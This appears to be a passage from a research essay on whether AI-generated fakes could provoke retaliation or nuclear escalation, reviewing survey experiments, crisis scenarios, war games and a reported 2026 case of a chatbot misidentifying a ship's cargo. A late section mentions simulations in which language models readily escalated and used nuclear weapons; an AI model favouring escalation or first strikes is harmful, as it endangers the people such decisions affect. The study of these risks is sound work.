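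When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, fact-checkers at the Iranian site Factnameh expected to see many old pictures with false captions. EDMO's *The First AI War* recounts that they found none at first, because residents were posting so many real ones. Instead, they found false claims that authentic photographs were fake. No experiment has measured how such claims affect the demand for retaliation. If people respond to them as they did to Clark and Lewandowsky's false label, the claims would reduce that demand without removing it.

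### Satellite pictures that contradict a government

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) uses survey experiments to test how commercial satellite images affect public opinion. It opens with a case from 2018, when President Trump met North Korea's leader and then declared that the country was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, analysts used such images to identify 13 hidden North Korean missile bases.

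In survey experiments, commercial satellite images shifted public opinion and made a president's claim more persuasive when they supported it and less persuasive when they contradicted it. A leader trying to calm the public after a fake could therefore benefit from a company's picture of the intact barracks, which could make an official denial more convincing than it would be alone.

The same effect would help a forger whose fake passes for a commercial image. People would treat the fake as independent evidence, and a truthful denial would look like a cover-up. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos ran their experiments when satellite images were hard to fake, so participants had little reason to doubt them. After the fakes of March 2026 and Google's brief experiment that July, satellite images may have less influence, whether genuine or forged.

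Genuine pictures can also increase pressure on a government that would prefer to avoid a confrontation. In Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos discuss more than 100 suspected missile silos that private analysts found in western China in 2021. The US military probably knew about them already. The two researchers suggest that it may have kept quiet partly to avoid domestic pressure to escalate, an option it lost once the pictures were public.

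### Whether democracies lose an advantage

Audience costs are supposed to help democracies in a crisis. A democratic leader who bluffs risks losing the next election, so opponents have reason to take the leader's threats seriously and may give way without a fight. In *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, Morse and Pratt (2025) argue that this advantage is shrinking. Citizens can punish a bluff only if they know what their leader threatened and what happened afterwards. When false stories spread quickly and people in the same country see different versions of events, fewer of them know either.

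An example with invented numbers shows how this could make a threat less believable. Suppose an opponent thinks a leader is equally likely to be resolved or bluffing. A resolved leader always makes the threat. A bluffer who fears punishment by voters makes it 20% of the time, so an opponent who hears it can be 83% sure that the leader is resolved. If voters can no longer tell who backed down, and bluffers therefore threaten 60% of the time, the opponent can be only 63% sure. Some opponents will then mistake a real threat for a bluff and resist it, leading to war.

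Morse and Pratt argue that autocracies should suffer less because they already control what their citizens see. Autocracies can also spread false stories in open societies more easily than democracies can in closed ones. In *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026), Morse and Pratt cite Russia's denial in 2014 that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian. The denial gave Russia time to take control, and 58 countries later abstained on a UN resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity. The case illustrates how a false story can delay other countries' response, but it offers little evidence about how voters judge their own leader's threats.

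In the same article, Morse and Pratt warn that misinformation like that in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan could lead citizens to demand retaliation for attacks that never occurred. They say this could easily happen but give no case in which it did.

Their argument about crisis bargaining also implies, though they don't emphasise it, that backing down does a leader less political damage if voters can't tell whether it happened. That is bad for a leader who needs a threat to be believed, but good for one who wants to end an exchange after both sides have struck, because face-saving claims depend on this confusion. If Snyder and Borghard are right that audience costs seldom matter in real crises, democracies have less of a bargaining advantage to lose.

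How the opponent's public reads a threat also matters, because a leader's fear of voters makes a threat more credible only if the other side knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, note that many experiments show citizens disapproving when their own leader backs down, and ask how people in the threatened country see the matter.

Morse and Pratt note that researchers have measured how misinformation spreads and how it affects public perceptions, but know much less about its effect on foreign policy decisions and bargaining between states. Leaders have intelligence agencies and usually know more than the public, which should make them harder to mislead. But some leaders hold on to beliefs that their own agencies contradict, and partisan loyalty can outweigh knowledge. Researchers also disagree about the effect on the public, and some of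 the studies that Morse and Pratt cite found that fake news hardly changes political opinions.

### Why the steps cannot simply be multiplied

No published experiment seems to have shown people a fabricated picture of a strike and then measured both whether they want retaliation and how they judge a leader who refuses. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* describes the nearest study, which was about written propaganda. Researchers examined 261 manifestos from real conflicts and found that leaders often presented attacks as defence. They then showed manifestos to two groups of 252 and 312 people. Participants readily believed the false accounts, and their support for the leaders rose. However, the study involved no images and no attack on the participants' own country.

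Multiplying the results for each step is a questionable way to fill the gap. Suppose that 40% of citizens see a fake of a bombed barracks, half of them believe it, believing it raises support for air strikes by 20 percentage points, and a correction removes 60% of that effect. By this method, the fake would raise national support by 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.4 = 1.6 percentage points, which few leaders would notice.

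The people who believe a fake may not be the people whose opinions it can change. Suppose that half of a country's citizens are hawks and half are doves, that everyone sees the fake, and that 60% of hawks and 10% of doves believe it. If most hawks already want air strikes, believing the fake might raise their support by only 2 points, compared with 40 points for doves. National support would then rise by 2.6 points. If believing the fake instead raised support by 40 points among hawks and 2 points among doves, national support would rise by 12.1 points. In both cases, average belief is 35% and the average effect of believing is 21 points. Multiplying these averages gives an increase of 7.4 points, which is far too high for the first case and far too low for the second.

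The calculation also leaves out any effect a fake has on people who don't believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants often relied on a video they knew to be fake. Some citizens could similarly grow angrier at an enemy after watching a video they know is fake.

The experiments also measure different outcomes, including ratings of John Carter's guilt, support for air strikes, and votes, which can't be converted into one another. Americans answered some of the questions, and Britons, Iraqis and Chinese answered others. A correction can also change how much restraint hurts a leader politically. If a president publishes a photograph of the intact barracks and the opposition calls it a forgery, the argument may draw in people who had never seen the original fake.

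Small errors also compound, so if each of four steps is overstated by 50%, the product is about five times too high. The errors could easily all be overestimates, because experiments make people pay attention. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who could not answer a question about what the video contained, which would rule out many of the people who scroll past a fake on their phones. The experiments could also understate the effect, because participants saw each fake once and alone, while people in a war may see it many times with angry comments from their friends.

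A single experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could describe a conflict to four groups. The first would see no picture, the second a fake image of a bombed barracks, the third the same fake with an official denial, and the fourth the fake with the denial and a satellite image of the intact building. Everyone would then say whether they wanted retaliation and what they thought of a leader who held back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for retaliation from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or some 6,250 in all. Schiff and colleagues recruited more than twice that many across their five experiments.

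## Crisis scenarios and war games on whether governments would act on a fake

Survey experiments measure what citizens want, but a few leaders and officers give the order to retaliate, and nobody can experiment on them during a war. Researchers have instead written fictional crisis scenarios and, less often, asked experienced people to play them out. Most of this work concerns nuclear war, where a mistake would do the most harm.

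### Lin's three crises

Stanford security researcher Herbert Lin argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that language models let far more people produce false text, images and video in enormous volumes. He warns that this could overload analysts and shorten the time leaders have to decide (quoted in Drollette, 2026, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*). Lin illustrates the danger with stories about a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

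The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) used much the same three settings, plus India and Pakistan, before convincing AI video existed. Experts seem to agree about where a false report could do the most harm, although they may be borrowing from one another.

The table reduces each setting to the steps any such story would need. These steps are inferred from the settings and past crises.

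| Setting | What has to happen | Has it happened in a real crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chinese and American forces are close together and expect trouble | Yes, during Chinese exercises around the island |
| Taiwan | False evidence shows that one side has attacked | Elsewhere, in the false reports of an Indian attack on Karachi in 2025 |
| Taiwan | The falsehood enters an intelligence report, and forces move | Yes, in 2026, through an AI error about a Chinese ship |
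| Taiwan | A leader orders an attack before the correction arrives | Yes, in the Gulf of Tonkin, after honest errors |
| North Korea | Both governments fear an attack | Yes, in 2017 |
| North Korea | A forged voice or video of an American official seems to confirm it | Partly, when someone imitated Marco Rubio's voice |
| North Korea | North Korea can't check for itself in time | Elsewhere, in Jordan in 1967 |
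| North Korea | Its leader fires first for fear of losing his weapons | No known case |
| NATO exercise | Russia suspects that the exercise hides a real attack | Possibly, during Able Archer in 1983 |
| NATO exercise | Fabricated evidence supports the suspicion | Partly, in Russia's "dirty bomb" claim of 2022 |
| NATO exercise | Russia's warning system seems to confirm it | Separately, in the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 |
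| NATO exercise | Russia's leader orders an attack | No |

Most of these steps have happened somewhere, but no known crisis has gone through a whole sequence because of a fake, and some of the real cases match the steps only loosely. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* recounts that whoever imitated Rubio, the US Secretary of State, was trying to get information out of his counterparts, not to frighten them into war. Russia itself made the "dirty bomb" claim that Ukraine was about to detonate a radioactive device. Drollette summarises an argument by Polina Sinovets that President Putin wanted an excuse in advance for using a nuclear weapon. If he had used one, the escalation would have been deliberate.

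### The report about a Chinese ship

The false report about the ship is the most instructive of these events because military forces began to move in response to it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

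*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report that looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

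One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. But extinction is a far more extreme outcome than the boarding of a cargo ship, and China would have had to choose to fight over the boarding. Nobody planted the report, so the incident is evidence of how a falsehood can spread inside a military, not of how easily an outsider could introduce one. Both sides of the argument can cite the incident, because vetting missed the falsehood until aircraft had taken off but caught it then.

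### Deepfakes and nuclear warning

A leader facing a nuclear attack may have only minutes to act. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) points out that American and Russian nuclear forces can launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles. An American president doesn't have to consult anyone before ordering a launch, and nobody can recall a missile afterwards.

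If the US warning system detects a threat, officials try to verify it. They may look at satellite data on known military sites and at foreign leaders' recent statements, but they also check social media and foreign news. Officers and political appointees then decide what to report to their superiors and how to present it.

Dumbacher thinks AI could corrupt this process in two ways. Software that interprets the warning data might report an attack that isn't happening. Engineers would struggle to train such software well, because nobody has launched a nuclear attack since 1945 and the software would have to learn from missile tests and synthetic data. A deepfake on open media might also convince an American leader that a Russian missile test was the start of an attack, or that a Chinese live-fire exercise was an attack on an ally.

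Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and have intelligence agencies tell policymakers when material is synthetic. Congress or the president might also require a period for intelligence staff to validate the evidence before a nuclear first strike. Dumbacher thinks the United States can wait because it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack.

The danger from deepfakes seems narrower than the danger from faulty warning software. A forged picture of an American base ruined by missiles implies an attack that satellites and radars should have detected. The picture would be more dangerous if it seemed to confirm an alarm that had already gone off, or if it showed damage from something that warning systems can miss, such as a small drone.

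### Why a government might not be fooled

A major power can check a picture from an unknown source against its own satellites, radars and people at its bases. Several layers of staff examine a report before it reaches the leader, and they all have a strong interest in not being fooled, because a mistake could start a war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials in a crisis put the chance that the enemy has just attacked at 5%. A video of the damage then surfaces, and they judge it ten times more likely to appear if the attack is real than if it isn't. Their estimate rises to 34%. They then check sensors that would miss only 1% of real attacks and never raise a false alarm. The sensors show nothing, and the estimate falls to 0.5%, well below where it started, because this result outweighs even a very convincing fake.

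Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for institutional rather than digital backstops against deepfakes. In 1983, a year of high tension, a Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In 1995, when tensions were lower, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia. Neither alarm led to a nuclear launch. Chatham House compares the two incidents to see how much tension contributes to misperception.

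Sceptics can also argue that leaders make mistakes without being deceived by fakes. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) mainly disputes the idea that governments will let machines launch nuclear weapons, and locates the danger in human judgement. Before the First World War, leaders wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which hastened the war. A similar belief about AI is common now. If officials already think that striking first wins, they may misread genuine evidence.

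### Why it might be fooled anyway

The sensors only help if their results arrive before the leader decides. For a strike abroad, the results can take a day or more. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut that to less than ten. Leaders also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, according to the same commentary.

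People with a strong interest in not being fooled still act too soon. In 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon took about 80 points off the Dow Jones share index within four minutes, according to the NATO Association of Canada. The fall was only about a quarter of one per cent, and traders can buy back their shares, whereas an air raid can't be undone.

Leaders also see pictures that their staff have not vetted. Dumbacher notes that Trump looks at deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and Trump himself says he asked about the Abraham Lincoln because of footage he had seen. The AI Frontiers commentary is sceptical about machines but accepts that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

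Smaller states have fewer sensors. If the sensors in the example would miss half of all attacks instead of 1%, finding nothing would lower the officials' belief that an attack happened only from 34% to 21%. They might then go on alert, and the other side might notice.

Sensors cannot check some false claims, such as a report that one state has threatened another. In 2016 a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes how Pakistan's defence minister responded with a thinly veiled nuclear threat on Twitter. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. A telephone call could have settled the matter, but the two countries have no diplomatic relations. The minister only posted a message, which is much less serious than moving missiles, but he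 was convinced without seeing a video. CISS has since warned that Pakistan's arrangements for communicating in a crisis are not designed for AI fakes.

The two camps agree more than they appear to. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) also blame human blind spots, which they think AI could amplify while flooding leaders with information. The main disagreement is over whether officials can correct each other's mistakes in the time available, which a war game could test.

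### Games with human players

NATO tested a similar situation in late 2025. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection software, made the fakes, and its head of public-sector business reported the outcome (Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*). The players were experienced military planners working under time pressure. Although they had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, they ordered military action in a fictional region because of a fake news video.

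The result is worrying because these were the people who are supposed to do the vetting. But Rauschenbach doesn't say how many people played, what the video showed, or whether any group played without it. Without results from such a group, nobody can tell how often planners would have ordered the action anyway. Players also expect something to happen in an exercise, and may reasonably guess that the organisers included a dramatic video for a reason. Rauschenbach concludes that militaries urgently need automated detection, which Reality Defender sells. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post, so it doesn't confirm the result independently.

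The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation, tests how people respond to an official warning. The player is the US president, who has been told that missiles are coming and has about 15 minutes to respond. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security recruited students and Washington policy professionals to play. The International Society for Presence Research's *15 minutes to save the world* carries a reporter's account of the simulation. Moritz Kütt, one of the researchers, told the reporter that the great majority of players had picked one of the three options offered. The reporter rejected all three and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and officials had confirmed the attack.

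The researchers think the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally (Princeton Program on Science and Global Security). A warning from one's own military is far more persuasive than an anonymous picture, so the game can't show how players would treat a fake. But it suggests that people under pressure choose from the options they are given, so advisers could encourage restraint by including "wait for confirmation" among them.

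In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran randomised crisis games for *Algorithmic Stability*, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not whether the evidence was false, but their design could be adapted to study fakes.

No published game seems to have shown some players a fabricated picture of strike damage and compared their decisions with those of players who never saw it. One reason may be the number of players needed, since each team makes only one decision at each point in a game. If 30% of teams would retaliate without the fake and 60% with it, researchers would need about 42 teams in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five people per team, they would have to recruit 420 experienced officials.

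Researchers can cheaply run thousands of games with language models in place of human players, but the results would be weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a fake. The best-known simulations of this kind tested how readily models escalate, and none seems to have used false information as a treatment. Even in a simulation that did, the model would not face the political and personal losses that a leader could, and its choices could depend on how researchers worded the instructions. A thousand runs of one model are also not equivalent to a sample of a thousand leaders, because all the responses come from the same source.

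War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* stresses that war games are useful because human players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers. In recent simulations at King's College London, language models tended to use nuclear weapons against each other, but RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. It favours more concrete scenarios and predicts that AI will help people think about escalation. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that if a model favours striking first in six simulations out of ten, planners may let that figure influence how they judge a real threat.

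### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show how a fake could lead to a war, if every step is possible. This helps planners look for the step that is easiest to block. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody could have checked the chatbot's sources before the aircraft took off.

A scenario can't establish how likely its chain of events is. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. If each has a 30% chance, the figure is 0.2%. The story could be equally gripping in both cases, and adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less probable. The overall risk from fakes could still be higher than the risk from any one story, because there may be many paths to escalation that nobody has written down.

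Past events can't supply the missing probabilities either. Each step has happened once, but in different decades and countries, which doesn't show how often they would all happen together. The steps may also make one another more likely, since a tense crisis attracts forgers and rushes the people who should be checking for fakes.

Open Nuclear Network (2026) estimates a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1% if it does not, which together imply about a 9% chance of deployment. The 1.3% covers every route to a nuclear exchange, so the chance of one that depends on a fake must be smaller.

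Researchers can also combine scenarios with forecasts. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a 2024 pilot study by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, examined whether forecasting could help assess the risk of escalation. It used hypothetical crises set in 2029 between the United States and China, North Korea or Russia, and specified each country's forces and policies. Researchers could study fabricated damage in the same way by giving two groups of forecasters the same crisis, with a fake strike picture in only one version, and asking both how likely retaliation is. The difference between their answers would measure only expert opinion about the fake's effect, but that is more than a scenario alone can provide.
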